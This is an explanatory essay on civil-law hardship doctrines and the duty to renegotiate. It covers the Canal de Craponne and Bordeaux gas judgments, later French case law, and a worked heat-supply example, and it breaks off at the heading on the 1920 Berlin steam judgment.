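# Civil-law hardship doctrines and the duty to renegotiate before a court adapts a contract

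## When circumstances change after a promise: the problem and the terms

In contract law, hardship means that performance is still possible but later events have fundamentally upset the balance between what each party gives and what it gets. For example, a supplier's costs may have doubled while its price stayed fixed, or a buyer may have to pay for something that no longer has any use. Civil-law systems are the mostly codified systems that descend from Roman law, as distinct from the common law of England and its former colonies. Many of them offer relief to the disadvantaged party, for whom the change is ruinous. A court may adapt the contract, which changes its terms and keeps it in force, or terminate it, which ends it for the future. Under several of these systems, the disadvantaged party is also expected to approach the other side before a court intervenes.

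In *Duty to renegotiate and contract adaptation in case of hardship*, Schwenzer and Muñoz (2019) list Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Brazil, Egypt, Russia and Taiwan among the countries that accept some form of hardship doctrine. Relief is the exception in all of them.

### The rule and its old rival

The rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Someone who has promised to deliver at a fixed price must deliver at that price, however much costs have changed since. A buyer who fixes a price for five years wants protection against a rise, and has usually given something up to get it. The rule preserves that protection, which would be worthless if every rise released the seller.

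The rival idea is *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "the clause that things stay as they are". On this view, every contract contains an unwritten condition that the promise binds only while the circumstances that mattered to it last. Rösler (2007), in *Hardship in German Codified Private Law*, quotes an old wording: "this condition is always understood: if matters remain in the same state". Church lawyers developed the doctrine in the Middle Ages, and legislators wrote it into the Bavarian code of 1756 and the Prussian code of 1794.

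The *clausula* then lost ground. Nineteenth-century liberals held that what the parties had freely agreed was law between them, and that courts had no business altering it (Horn 1985, *Changes in Circumstances and the Revision of Contracts in Some European Laws*). Critics also complained, fairly, that the *clausula* was vague, since almost any disappointed party can point to something that has changed. The French and German civil codes left it out, and it survived mainly in treaty law. The price rises of the First World War reopened the question for private contracts. By the end of 1921, Rösler notes, German prices stood at 35 times their pre-war level, and a seller who had agreed to take payment later in marks would receive next to nothing. Today's hardship rules grew out of that experience, with much tighter conditions than the *clausula* had.

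### Impossible, ruinous or pointless

Not every change of circumstances is a case of hardship, and the vocabulary is easy to muddle.

Performance may become impossible, as when a shipowner hires out a particular vessel and it sinks before the voyage. Roman lawyers accepted that nobody owes the impossible (*impossibilium nulla est obligatio*). But impossibility alone does not determine whether the debtor, the party who owes the performance, must pay damages. That depends on the cause, and an owner who sank the ship through carelessness will normally have to pay. The narrower term, force majeure, refers to an outside event that prevents performance and excuses the debtor. Brunner (2009), in *Force Majeure and Hardship under General Contract Principles*, adds that the debtor must not have assumed the risk of that event. Some legal systems do not use the term. Horn reports that when the Iranian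 revolution halted the delivery and installation of equipment in Iran, the German Federal Court treated the matter in 1982 as ordinary impossibility without fault.

Performance may also remain possible but become ruinously expensive. Horn's example is a seller of Sudanese peanuts who had counted on shipping them through the Suez Canal. When the canal closes, the peanuts have to go around Africa at several times the cost. The goods and ships are still available, so the expense is the only obstacle to delivery.

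Performance may also remain possible at no extra cost but become pointless. Suppose a buyer agrees to buy a plot of land to build on, and the authorities then prohibit building there. The seller can still transfer the land and the buyer can still pay, but the land has lost its value to the buyer. The example comes from *Chapter 6* of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts that an intergovernmental institute in Rome publishes with official comments.

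Hardship covers the peanut seller and the land buyer if the change is grave enough and the other conditions hold. The shipowner's case instead falls under impossibility and, if the event came from outside, force majeure. Under the UNIDROIT comments, the land buyer's case must meet two further requirements. The loss of value must be objectively measurable, so a change of mind does not count, and both parties must have known, or ought to have known, the purpose of the purchase.

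The line between impossible and ruinous performance is less sharp than these examples suggest. German law teachers like to discuss a ring that falls into a lake after its owner has sold it. The seller could drain the lake and search the bottom, so delivery is strictly possible, but German law allows the seller to refuse because the cost would be out of all proportion to the buyer's interest in the ring. Rösler contrasts this with a supplier of oil after a sharp rise in the oil price. The supplier's costs have gone up, but so has the value of the oil to the buyer, who would have to pay the new price anywhere else, so the cost of delivery is not out of proportion to the buyer's interest. Any complaint by the supplier would be that the exchange has become grossly unfair, which is a complaint about hardship.

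Some events qualify as both force majeure and hardship. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, the affected party may then invoke force majeure if it seeks an excuse for not performing, or hardship if it would rather keep the contract on new terms.

Under the doctrine of frustration, English common law releases the parties when an event makes performance impossible or "radically different" from what they undertook, but extra cost is not enough. *A Theory of Frustration and Its Effect* (Peari and Golestani, 2022) recounts the Davis Contractors case of 1956, in which a builder spent £115,233 on a contract priced at £94,424 and had to bear the loss. Frustration ends the contract because English courts have no power to rewrite it. In most American states, sales law may also excuse a party whose performance has become severely more burdensome.

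### A heat supply contract in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a company agrees to supply heat to the owner of a housing estate for ten years at a fixed price of 100 euros a unit. When they sign, a unit costs the company 80 euros to produce. Some years later, an event neither side expected drives up fuel prices, and the cost rises to 180 euros a unit.

| Euros per unit | At signing | After the change |
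|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 80 | 180 |
| Supplier's margin (price minus cost) | +20 | −80 |

The supplier's cost has risen by 125 per cent, and it now loses as much on each unit it delivers as it earned on four units in the good years. Performance has become ruinous for the supplier, but it is still possible because the boilers work, and it still serves its purpose because the tenants need heat as much as before.

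If the contract stands as written, the supplier loses 80 euros on every unit for the rest of the ten years. If it ends, the supplier's losses stop and the customer has to find heat elsewhere, presumably at a price near the new cost. Adaptation allows a wide range of outcomes between these two. A price of 180 would let the supplier break even, and a price of 200 would restore its old margin of 20 and put the whole increase on the customer. Splitting the increase of 100 equally gives a price of 150, at which the supplier still loses 30 a unit. Each euro added to the price moves one euro of loss from the supplier to the customer, so a decision to adapt the contract does not by itself settle how the increase is divided.

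### The steps that many hardship rules share

*Hardship in Transnational Commercial Contract* (Pédamon and Chuah, 2013) found that the international rules on hardship follow much the same pattern. They define a serious and unforeseeable change, restate that contracts bind, and then, in most cases, provide for renegotiation, an adaptation imposed from outside, or both. Many national rules contain some of the same elements. The full sequence has four steps, and legal systems differ on each: the change meets a threshold, a party asks to renegotiate, performance continues in the meantime, and a court may adapt or terminate the contract.

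To pass the threshold, the heat supplier would typically have to show that the change was fundamental, that it could not reasonably have taken the change into account when it signed, that the event was beyond its control, and that it had not taken on the risk. There is no agreed figure for "fundamental". Schwenzer and Muñoz report that Brunner has proposed 100 per cent as a rule of thumb for standard cases, which the heat supplier would exceed. But they also point to courts and arbitrators who refused relief for price movements of more than 100 per cent in international sales, where traders have to expect larger swings. The length of the contract and the usual profit margins in the trade also matter.

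The supplier may have more trouble with the question of risk than with the percentage. After the oil crisis of 1973, a German oil importer refused to keep supplying a city at the agreed price, and it lost in the Federal Court. According to Rösler, the court held that the importer should have built up a reserve when the crisis became apparent. The parties had also agreed a fixed price, which indicated who bore the risk of a change in oil prices, and the contract had only two and a half months left to run. A heat supplier with years left on its contract is in a better position on the remaining term, but it would face the same argument about the fixed price.

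A renegotiation request is the disadvantaged party's demand that the other side discuss new terms. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, the party must make the request without undue delay and give its grounds, so that the other side can judge whether the claim is serious. A duty to renegotiate goes further by obliging both parties to negotiate in good faith, though not to reach an agreement. The Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars, contain such a duty and allow a court to award damages against a party that refuses to negotiate or breaks off talks in bad faith. A later European text, the Draft Common Frame of Reference, instead makes an attempt at negotiation a condition of relief, without imposing a duty to negotiate. Italian and Dutch law impose no such duty, according to Schwenzer and Muñoz. Experts have disagreed about German law. Horn concluded from the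 court decisions of his day that the parties must normally try to renegotiate first, but Schwenzer and Muñoz report that, since the doctrine was codified in section 313 of the civil code, the prevailing view has been that a party may go straight to court.

Schwenzer and Muñoz think that the law should not impose a duty to renegotiate. Constructive talks depend on trust, which no court can order, and in a complicated dispute it is very hard to prove that someone walked away in bad faith. They concede that renegotiation is attractive because it leaves the result to the parties and can save the contract.

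The supplier must normally keep supplying heat while the parties renegotiate. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a request for renegotiation does not in itself entitle anyone to withhold performance. The UNIDROIT comments say this is because the remedy is exceptional and open to abuse. Without the rule, a party could stop delivering simply by alleging hardship. But the supplier goes on losing 80 euros a unit during the talks, which gives the customer a reason to prolong them. Either side may therefore go to court if they have not agreed within a reasonable time.

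The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars, takes a different approach in *Hardship under the CISG* (2020), its opinion on the 1980 United Nations sales convention (CISG). In the Council's view, the buyer cannot claim performance or damages from a seller in hardship while the hardship lasts. A seller may therefore stop delivering if it gives notice in time and turns out to be right about the hardship.

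Legal systems give courts different powers once a hardship dispute reaches them. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a judge who finds hardship may terminate or adapt the contract if that is reasonable, and may also direct the parties to resume negotiations or leave the terms as they are. In Germany adaptation has priority, and termination is available only when adaptation is impossible or would be too hard on one side. In Italy the disadvantaged party asks for termination, and the other party can avert it by offering a fair change of terms. French judges could not adapt or terminate private contracts for hardship until Article 1195 of the civil code took effect in 2016. The CISG Advisory Council's opinion is that a court may neither adapt nor end a contract under the sales convention.

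Horn gives two reasons for even a judge with full powers to hope that the parties will settle the matter themselves. A court's task is to decide according to law, not to plan two companies' future cooperation. A court also cannot take account of everything the parties know about their own business. It can raise a price from 100 euros to 150, but if the sensible answer is a new boiler, another fuel and a longer contract to pay for both, the supplier and its customer will have to work that out between them.

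## The Canal de Craponne judgment of 1876: French courts refuse to revise

The rule that kept French judges from adapting private contracts until 2016 comes from a dispute over irrigation water in Provence. On 6 March 1876 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private law, decided *De Galliffet v Commune de Pélissanne*, which lawyers usually call the Canal de Craponne case. The contract disadvantaged the canal's owner, who had to supply water at a price his predecessor had agreed three centuries earlier.

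### A fee fixed for ever

In agreements of 1560 and 1567, Adam de Craponne undertook to build a canal to water the orchards, vines and meadows of Pélissanne. *Imprévision. Contrat a exécution successive. Changement des circonstances* (Terré and Lequette, 2008) reprints long extracts from the lower courts' decisions, which set out the terms. The landowners made a single payment towards construction of 20 florins per carteirade, a local measure of about 1.9 hectares. After the first three years they also owed 3 sols per carteirade each time they watered their land, in perpetuity. In return, Craponne promised to maintain the canal and three bridges at his own expense, also in perpetuity.

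The parties considered some future risks. The commune, for example, promised never to tax the income from the canal. But the parties made no provision for a fall in the value of money. Doralt (2012) finds this unsurprising in *Der Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage*, since few people at the time were aware of the problem and no general price index existed.

By the 1830s the 3 sols had become 15 centimes, and Craponne's obligations had passed to the marquis de Galliffet. He had to buy the water, pay the man who distributed it and keep the canal and bridges in repair, and the fee no longer came close to covering these costs. The evidence for his complaint was strong. According to an official report of 1778, the canal could not last long unless the fees went up. The mayor and his deputies admitted in 1802 that the payments were generally insufficient, and in 1804 the prefect lent public money to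 get water into the canal at all.

The marquis sued in 1834 for a fee of 60 centimes. The civil court at Aix agreed in 1841, relying on the jurist Julien, who had written that a long-running contract must be brought back to equity when the passage of time makes it unjust. After years of litigation over side issues, the Aix court of appeal confirmed the 60 centimes on 31 December 1873, but only for the future. It set 30 centimes for the previous forty years because wages had been much lower in 1834. The Cour de cassation quashed both increases.

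| Fee per carteirade, each watering (centimes) | Original agreement | Aix court of appeal, 1873 | After the Cour de cassation's ruling, 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1834 to 1874 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| From 1874 | 15 | 60 | 15 |

### How the court reasoned

Until 2016, article 1134 of the civil code provided that lawfully formed agreements took the place of law for those who made them. The parties could revoke them only by mutual consent or for causes the law authorised, and had to perform them in good faith.

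The Aix court of appeal had accepted the first two sentences of Article 1134 but made an exception for contracts with periodic payments. It reasoned that such a contract rests on a balance between the payments and the burdens, and that a court may restore that balance once it is gone. The Cour de cassation rejected the exception. It first held that Article 1134 applied to a sixteenth-century contract because the article merely repeated principles the law had always followed. It then held that the rule was general and absolute, and covered contracts performed over long periods like any others. Courts therefore could not take time and circumstances into account to change what the parties had freely accepted, "however equitable it may seem to them", in the translation accompanying the University of Texas' *De Gallifet v. Commune de Pélissanne*.

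Both steps are open to question. Doralt points out that lawyers before the code had not all agreed that contracts were unchangeable, and the Aix judges had quoted one who thought they could be changed. mafr.fr's *Civ., 6 mars 1876, Commune de Pélissanne c./ marquis de Galliffet* (2011) adds that the court moved from the binding force of a contract to its immunity from revision, which does not obviously follow. A contract can bind both parties and still be open to correction by a judge in extreme cases. The court also saw no difficulty in converting 3 sols, in a currency that no longer existed, into 15 centimes without considering what the money would buy.

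The ruling left the marquis and the irrigators free to agree on a higher fee, but the irrigators had no duty to discuss one. After the judgment, they had little reason to do so unless they feared that the canal would fall into ruin.

Commentators can only speculate about why the court was so strict. The short commentary on mafr.fr treats the ruling as political and traces it to a distrust of judicial fairness that goes back to the Parlements, the higher courts of the old monarchy. Doralt suspects that the claimant's identity also played a part. By 1876 the marquis was a celebrated and widely hated general who had inherited a fortune and was far from ruin. His identity may have mattered, but the court had already taken the same position in 1856, when the Crimean War raised the cost of contracts to supply substitutes for conscripts, so it probably would have ruled the same way without him.

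### Certainty, clauses and the fear of judges

After 1876 the Cour de cassation applied the rule to livestock leases, to coal deliveries at a fixed price and, in 1979, to a warehousing contract. Terré and Lequette think it did so by choice, because the code offered several ways to reach the opposite result. The judges could have relied on the third sentence of Article 1134 and found that insisting on a crushing bargain was contrary to good faith. They could have used Article 1135, which bound the parties to whatever equity required of their agreement. They could also have read the old *clausula* into every long contract.

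The courts held back partly for legal reasons. A debtor in bad faith might use revision to escape a promise, and nobody could predict what a judge would think fair. There was also an economic argument. If a court raises the price a customer pays, the customer may be unable to perform its contracts with others, which may leave those others unable to perform theirs. A judge sees one contract at a time and cannot tell how far these effects will spread. On this view, relief is a job for the legislature, which can see how many people a crisis affects. The French parliament sometimes intervened. A law of 1918 let judges cancel or suspend certain commercial contracts made before the war, though Doralt reports that the courts applied it very sparingly.

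The other main argument is that the parties can protect themselves. They can link the price to an index, let the buyer invoke a competitor's better offer, or agree to renegotiate if circumstances change. Terré and Lequette go further and argue that the rule's harshness is useful because it gives the parties a strong reason to write a clause that suits their contract. Terré and Lequette report that such clauses had left almost nothing to litigate. The comparative lawyer René David drew the opposite conclusion and asked what use there was in a default rule that lawyers advise everyone to exclude.

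Doralt's objection is more practical. French law generally prohibits clauses that simply tie a price to inflation, and accepts an index only if it is related to the contract, such as construction costs for the rent of business premises. Parties are therefore left to provide for inflation themselves, but generally cannot use the simplest means of doing so. They may lawfully agree to renegotiate, but the courts have not given such agreements much force. Terré and Lequette complain that a Cour de cassation ruling of 3 October 2006 left a party bound by a hardship clause only as far as it wished to be.

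Experience abroad also counts against the rule. By the time Terré and Lequette wrote, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Greece and Portugal had all dropped the strict position, apparently without the feared insecurity. This seems to test the main argument for the rule fairly directly, since the French courts had hoped it would provide certainty.

### Huard and the return of good faith

The Cour de cassation never openly abandoned the 1876 rule. In the 1990s, however, its commercial chamber began using the good-faith provision of Article 1134 to hold parties liable for failing to help a contracting partner in difficulty.

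Michel Huard ran a garage and petrol station at Lisieux, in Normandy. Mestre (1993), in *Une bonne foi franchement conquérante*, gives the background. In 1970 Huard agreed to buy his petrol from BP for fifteen years at its list price for branded dealers, and BP lent him equipment and advanced him 471,000 francs. He sold less than planned, so in 1981 they extended the contract to the end of 1988 to give him time to repay. In 1982 and 1983 the state freed retail petrol prices, which it had previously fixed, and competitors began to offer discounts that Huard could not match. BP proposed that he become its commission agent, with BP bearing the cost of the discounts. He refused because he wanted to keep setting his own prices. In 1985 he asked for more help, and BP offered him the same agency contract, his existing terms, or release from the contract once he had paid his debts.

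Huard sued for 250,000 francs and lost in the commercial court, but the Paris court of appeal awarded him 150,000. The Cour de cassation (1992) dismissed BP's appeal on 3 November 1992. Huard had to buy his fuel exclusively from BP, had invested in the station, and was paying more for petrol than motorists paid at stations run by BP's own agents. BP had failed to perform the contract in good faith by depriving him of the means to charge competitive prices. BP argued that the rules on discriminatory pricing prevented it from charging him less. The court answered that BP could have made a commercial cooperation agreement with him, under exceptions that the authorities had always accepted.

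Mestre thought that the way was now probably open to revision for imprévision (an unforeseen change of circumstances). He noted that the result was one-sided, since Huard could hold BP to his original status as an independent dealer while BP had to give way on the price. But he warned against reading too much into a case that involved an exclusive contract, a long relationship and heavy investment. The remedy was also limited, since the courts awarded damages but did not fix a new price.

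The commentary with University of Texas' *Société française des pétroles BP v. Huard* (1992) identifies a further difficulty. Imprévision concerns events outside both parties' control. The state freed the prices, but BP chose to supply other outlets on better terms. *Huard* is therefore good authority that a supplier must look for a solution with a captive dealer whom its own pricing is driving out of the market. It is much weaker authority for a duty to renegotiate when neither party caused the rise in costs, although Philippe, in slides for the European Law Institute, lists it simply as an obligation of renegotiation.

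The commercial chamber's decision of 24 November 1998 in *Chevassus-Marche* has the same limitation. A commercial agent complained of competition from central purchasing organisations that obtained their goods from the companies he represented. The lower court refused to revise his contract, and the Cour de cassation quashed its decision. Terré and Lequette count this as a step towards renegotiation of the price, but they point out that here too one of the parties had caused the situation.

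### From the 2004 ruling to Soffimat

The first civil chamber's ruling of 16 March 2004 is known mostly for the dispute that followed it. Some commentators read its ambiguous wording as a sign that the court was about to accept revision for imprévision. According to Terré and Lequette, senior judges immediately said this reading was mistaken, but professors continued to argue about it. Doralt is much less hopeful about the ruling. On his reading, it recognises a duty to renegotiate that requires almost nothing. A party can attend a meeting, declare that it will not agree on the basis of the proposals made, and leave, provided that it does not act abusively. Terré and Lequette make a similar complaint about the 2006 hardship-clause case.

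Two appeal courts went further. In 1976 the Paris court ordered EDF, the state electricity company, and Shell to renegotiate an oil supply contract after its price revision formula had broken down. It gave them six months, under an observer, and said it would settle the matter itself if they failed. They reached agreement in time. However, they had promised in their contract to renegotiate, so the court was largely enforcing what they had agreed. In 2007 the Nancy court found a duty to renegotiate where the contract let a supplier pass on extra environmental costs but did not cover gains. The supplier had received free emissions allowances and made an unexpected profit of three to four million euros by selling the surplus, and its customer wanted a share. Neither party faced ruin, so the decision is hard to fit into any ordinary account of hardship.

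*Soffimat*, which the commercial chamber decided on 29 June 2010, is closer to a true hardship case. According to Doralt, a company had agreed to maintain two engines at a power plant for twelve years, including one major overhaul after 30,000 hours. It claimed that higher raw material prices had more than tripled its expected costs, and it refused to do the overhaul without a higher fee. After talks failed, the customer obtained an urgent order from the president of the court. Such an order is available only if the obligation is "not seriously disputable". The Cour de cassation quashed it because the lower court had not examined whether the rise in costs made the obligation disputable.

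The company's argument rested on *cause* rather than good faith. The old code required every obligation to have a *cause*, or reason, which in a sale or service contract is normally what the other side gives in return. The company said that its costs had risen so far that this reason had disappeared. Ghestin, a leading contract scholar, thought that the court had decided very little, because it had only asked for the facts to be examined. Most commentators replied that the facts could matter only if a rise in costs could destroy the *cause*, and Doralt finds that reply compelling. Even so, the ruling leaves open whether the contract would then end, the parties would have to renegotiate, or something else would follow. The court also gave the decision its lowest grade of publication, which suggests that it did not intend the decision to overturn a rule from 1876.

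### French private law before the 2016 reform

In 2015, a French civil court could not have raised the price for a heat supplier in the position described earlier, with a price of 100 euros and costs of 180. The supplier might have claimed damages if the customer had caused the imbalance or behaved abusively in talks. It could also have tried the argument about *cause*, but could not have known whether it would succeed. An established right to compensation for unforeseen changes existed only in public contracts, where the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had awarded it since 1916.

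Doralt concludes that the strict rule had by then failed on its own terms, because the courts kept refusing revision in principle while allowing something like it on scattered grounds, which left the parties with neither relief nor certainty. The reformers had reached a similar view. Three drafts of a new law of obligations circulated from 2006 onwards, and all provided for renegotiation but differed on what a judge could do if it failed. The Catala draft let a judge order talks and then let either party leave without paying damages. The justice ministry's draft required performance to continue during the talks. Afterwards, the judge could adapt the contract only with both parties' consent, and could otherwise end it. The government settled the question with an ordinance of 10 February 2016, which added Article 1195 to the civil code.

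## The Bordeaux gas judgment of 1916: keep supplying and be compensated

In France, administrative courts hear disputes over public contracts, such as a city's contract with the company that lights its streets. On 30 March 1916, forty years after the civil courts had refused to revise the canal contract at Pélissanne, the Conseil d'État ruled on a gas company's losses from wartime coal prices. It held that the company had to keep supplying Bordeaux and that the city owed it compensation for part of the loss, but it did not change the contract price.

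### The concession and the price of coal

The Compagnie générale d'éclairage de Bordeaux held a concession, a contract under which a business runs a public service and earns its income from the users. Fernandez reports in *Guerre et crise d'approvisionnement à l'origine d'un changement d'opérateur* that in 1904 the city gave the company the exclusive right to supply gas and light the streets for thirty years. The company could also sell electricity in the districts around the centre. In return, it accepted strict limits on its charges, including a maximum price for gas.

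The company made its gas from British coal. According to Fernandez, it paid an average of 54 francs a tonne in 1913–14, 74 francs in 1914–15 and 92 francs in 1915–16. It wanted to charge its customers more, but the city refused because it did not want to add to their difficulties. The company then asked the local administrative court for a higher gas price and for compensation from the city. It lost on 30 July 1915 and appealed to the Conseil d'État.

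The company claimed that the maximum gas price assumed coal at 28 francs a tonne, and that the city should therefore bear every franc above that. But according to Fernandez's figures, the company was already paying nearly twice as much before the war, in years he describes as happy ones for the business. The two figures probably measure different things.

### A ruling against both sides

The Conseil d'État (1916) started from the same principle as the lower court. A concession contract settles what each side owes until it expires, and the price of raw materials is a risk that may help or hurt the company. Each side is presumed to have allowed for that risk before signing.

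The war had raised the price of coal beyond any such allowance. The enemy occupied most of the coal-producing regions of continental Europe, the authorities had requisitioned ships, and the war at sea made transport steadily harder. The cost of making gas had therefore risen beyond the most extreme increase the parties could have envisaged. This had "absolutely upset" the economy of the contract, meaning the balance between the company's burdens and its income. The judges also called the situation force majeure, but in stricter usage it was hardship, because the company could still make gas.

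The city wanted the court to apply the contract as if the rise in coal prices were ordinary, and the company wanted to bear none of the cost of coal above 28 francs. The court rejected both positions. It required the company to maintain the service with all its means of production and to bear the share of the exceptional loss that a reasonable interpretation of the contract left with it. The city had to cover the rest for as long as the abnormal situation lasted.

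The court left the parties to agree on special conditions for continuing the service. If they could not, the case would return to the local court, which would decide the compensation. Neither side had a duty to negotiate, but both now knew that the city would have to pay something if they failed to agree.

Fernandez reports that the company lost on electricity charges, where the Conseil d'État upheld the lower court. He suggests that this was because the company was mainly a gas business and because coal's share of the cost of a kilowatt-hour was much harder to work out.

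### Why the public service made a difference

The court reasoned mainly that the general interest required the company to continue the service. The people of Bordeaux depended on gas for light and heat and had no part in the dispute. Holding the company to its contract might have bankrupted it, and releasing it would have cut off the gas at once, but compensation avoided both outcomes.

This reason does not fully distinguish Bordeaux from Pélissanne, where the farmers also depended on a single, endangered supply. But the Cour de cassation treated the canal as a matter of private agreement and gave no weight to whether the supply survived.

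Like the civil judges, the Conseil d'État did not replace the old fee with a new one. But it added a payment for what French lawyers call extra-contractual charges, the costs that lie outside what the contract was meant to cover. Administrative judges still may not rewrite the terms or set new tariffs; they may only award compensation. The Conseil d'État's *Avis relatif aux possibilités de modification du prix ou des tarifs* (2022) confirms this limit, citing decisions going back to 1927. The remedy is therefore not adaptation in the strict sense, although it can have much the same effect on the company's accounts.

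The judgment kept gas flowing in Bordeaux, but with difficulty. Fernandez recounts that the city and the company negotiated a modest increase in charges, which did not balance the company's books. The city also had to advance money for coal, because the company could not pay for it and the furnaces would otherwise have gone out.

Relations never recovered. Councillors calculated that the shareholders had made very large profits before the war and felt that they had since refused to bear their share of the risk. In June 1918 the council voted to take over the service, and a municipal body ran it from 1 July 1919.

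### The conditions for compensation

The rule is now in the third paragraph of Article L. 6 of the public procurement code. A contractor who keeps performing has a right to compensation if an unforeseeable event external to the parties temporarily upsets the balance of the contract. The Conseil d'État believes Parliament meant to codify the case law without changing it or specifying its conditions, so the older decisions still govern the details.

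The event must first be external to both parties, as the war was. If the public authority itself changes the contract, the contractor relies on a separate rule that preserves the contract's financial balance.

The event must also be unforeseeable. In practice the courts look mainly at the scale of the increase. Anyone signing a thirty-year gas contract in 1904 could foresee that coal would become more expensive, but few people would have allowed for the prices of 1916. Compensation is still possible if the contract has no clause linking its price to costs, or has one that is too weak to prevent the upset. In the Conseil d'État's *Société du gaz et de l'électricité de Nice c. Ville de Nice* (1919), the contract did not adjust the gas price for the price of coal, and the court still required an inquiry into how far the price of coal had risen.

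The increase must then upset the economy of the contract, which means the contractor must be running an operating deficit, not just making a lower profit. There is no fixed percentage threshold. On Fernandez's averages, the price of the company's coal rose by about 70 per cent between 1913–14 and 1915–16, less than the doubling of costs that Brunner proposes as a rule of thumb for hardship. The Conseil d'État expects a concession holder to absorb more than an ordinary public contractor, because a concession by definition transfers some of the risk of running the service.

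Finally, the upset must be temporary. The Préfecture de la Corse-du-Sud advises public buyers that courts assess the upset over the period of exceptional conditions. A contractor can therefore receive compensation for one disastrous year even if the contract as a whole remains in balance.

The parties can waive the right to compensation, but only in clear terms. A contractor has no claim left if it signs an amendment during the crisis, accepts a lump sum in full settlement and gives up any further compensation.

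### How the courts calculate the sum

The Bordeaux dispute returned to the Conseil d'État because the parties disagreed about which costs and gains to count. The local court had told its experts to consider only fuel. The Conseil d'État widened the inquiry in *Compagnie générale d'éclairage de Bordeaux c. Ville de Bordeaux* (1923). The company could include wages, overheads, other materials and the lower yield of poor coal. The city could offset these with the higher price of coke and other by-products and the company's extra profits from electricity. This partly answered the councillors' complaint, because the company could not claim its losses on gas while leaving out its wartime gains.

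The experts had to begin with the limit price, the highest cost of making gas that the parties could have expected when they signed. They then had to value the loss beyond that limit, from the day the company's costs passed it, and decide how much of that loss the company should bear.

To illustrate the method, suppose that the heat supplier described earlier holds a concession from a town and sells residents 100,000 units a year at the agreed price of 100 euros each. Its cost per unit has risen from 80 euros to 180, and the experts set the limit at 110 euros. The company also earns an extra 1 million euros a year because the electricity from its plant now sells for more. The court makes the company bear 10 per cent of the remaining loss.

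| Step (all figures invented) | Calculation | Million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Loss beyond the limit | (180 − 110) × 100,000 | 7.0 |
| Loss after the extra electricity profit | 7.0 − 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Company's share | 10% of 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Compensation from the town | 6.0 − 0.6 | 5.4 |

The company receives 10 million euros from residents and spends 18 million on heat. Even with the electricity profit and the compensation, it finishes the year 1.6 million short. Of that, 1 million comes from costs between the price of 100 euros and the limit of 110, which are ordinary business risk. The other 0.6 million is the company's share of the exceptional loss. The compensation leaves the company as well off as a price of 154 euros would, but residents still pay 100 and the town pays the difference. The payments stop when costs return to normal.

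The compensation depends heavily on the limit. If the experts had set the limit at 120 euros instead of 110, compensation would have fallen by 0.9 million euros, whereas doubling the company's share to 20 per cent would have reduced it by only 0.6 million. But the limit is the hardest figure to establish, because the experts have to reconstruct the worst case that the two parties could have imagined years earlier, probably without ever discussing it.

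### What happens to a contractor that stops

A contractor that stops performing loses its right to compensation for imprévision. The Conseil d'État explained in 2022 that the payment exists to keep the public service going, so a contractor can claim it only if it keeps meeting its obligations and runs a deficit as a result. Article 1195 of the civil code also requires performance to continue while the parties renegotiate.

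A city dissatisfied with its supplier may also seek forfeiture of the concession. Bougault (1923), in *La Déchéance des Concessionnaires d'Energie électrique*, comments on the Conseil d'État's forfeiture ruling of 26 January 1923 in a dispute between the city of Toulon and its lighting company.

A contractor bears the losses first and is compensated much later. In July 1923, four years after the Bordeaux company had stopped running the service, the Conseil d'État was still instructing experts on the company's losses up to June 1919. The end of a contract does not in itself bar a claim, but the contractor has to survive long enough to bring one. It can reduce this risk by asking for money early, and the Bordeaux company obtained advances on its coal. The authority has a reason to agree, because it will have to find another supplier if the contractor fails.

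### When the upset is permanent

Compensation is meant to keep a service running during a crisis. If costs never came down, the public authority would indefinitely pay compensation that the contract did not provide for. The Conseil d'État dealt with this problem on 9 December 1932.

The city of Cherbourg had entrusted a tramway to a company, which claimed compensation for losses between 1916 and 1926. In September 1922 the city had allowed the company to raise fares freely, and the lower court concluded that the city therefore owed nothing for the period that followed. According to the Conseil d'État's *Tramways de Cherbourg* (1932), however, fares had by then reached a level that the company could not usefully exceed, presumably because higher fares would have driven passengers away.

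The city had to help the company keep the trams running only if the situation was temporary. If the company could no longer balance its costs and income, the upset counted as force majeure, and the city did not have to maintain an unviable service at the taxpayers' expense. If the two sides could not then agree on a new way to run the service, either could ask the court to terminate the concession, and the court could award compensation when it did so.

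The distinction between temporary and permanent problems is sensible but hard to apply while events are unfolding. Ten years after fares had reached their ceiling, the Conseil d'État could not tell from the file which kind of problem the company faced, and it sent the case back for further inquiry. A company in that position does not know whether the difficulty is temporary, in which case the city will pay, or permanent, in which case the city has no duty to support the service.

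### The 2022 opinion on price changes

In June 2022, with prices rising sharply, the economy minister asked the Conseil d'État how far public authorities could go to help their contractors. The Conseil d'État, which also advises the government, replied on 15 September with an opinion that does not bind the courts. One difficulty was that European directives of 2014 restrict changes to a public contract without a new competition, because a generous change might be unfair to the losing bidders.

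The opinion allows the parties to change the price alone, even if the work stays the same. If they rely on unforeseeable circumstances, the contractor's extra costs or lost income must exceed what the parties could reasonably have expected, and the change may not go further than those circumstances require. For most public authorities, each such change is also limited to 50 per cent of the contract's original value. The parties can agree more freely on changes of up to 10 per cent for supplies, services and concessions, or 15 per cent for building works, if the amount stays below the European thresholds. Even then, the authority should not use public money to cover a risk that the contractor accepted when it signed.

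The parties may instead leave the price unchanged and sign a temporary compensation agreement. This agreement covers only the exceptional costs and must state the period it applies to. The 50 per cent limit does not apply to the agreement because it does not change the contract. Nor does the limit apply to compensation that a court awards.

A contractor may always ask for a new price, but the authority has no duty to propose or accept one. The contractor can insist only on compensation, and only if it meets the conditions. The contractor still has a stronger negotiating position than the marquis de Galliffet had at Pélissanne, because a public authority that refuses every proposal may have to pay compensation set by a court.

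## The Berlin steam judgment of 1920 and how it became BGB §313

The Conseil d'État awarded the Bordeaux gas company compensation but did not change its price. Four years later the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held in a case about steam for a business tenant in Berlin that a judge could raise the price in a private contract. The rule that developed from this decision has been in section 313 of the German civil code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) since 2002.

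### The landlord's loss

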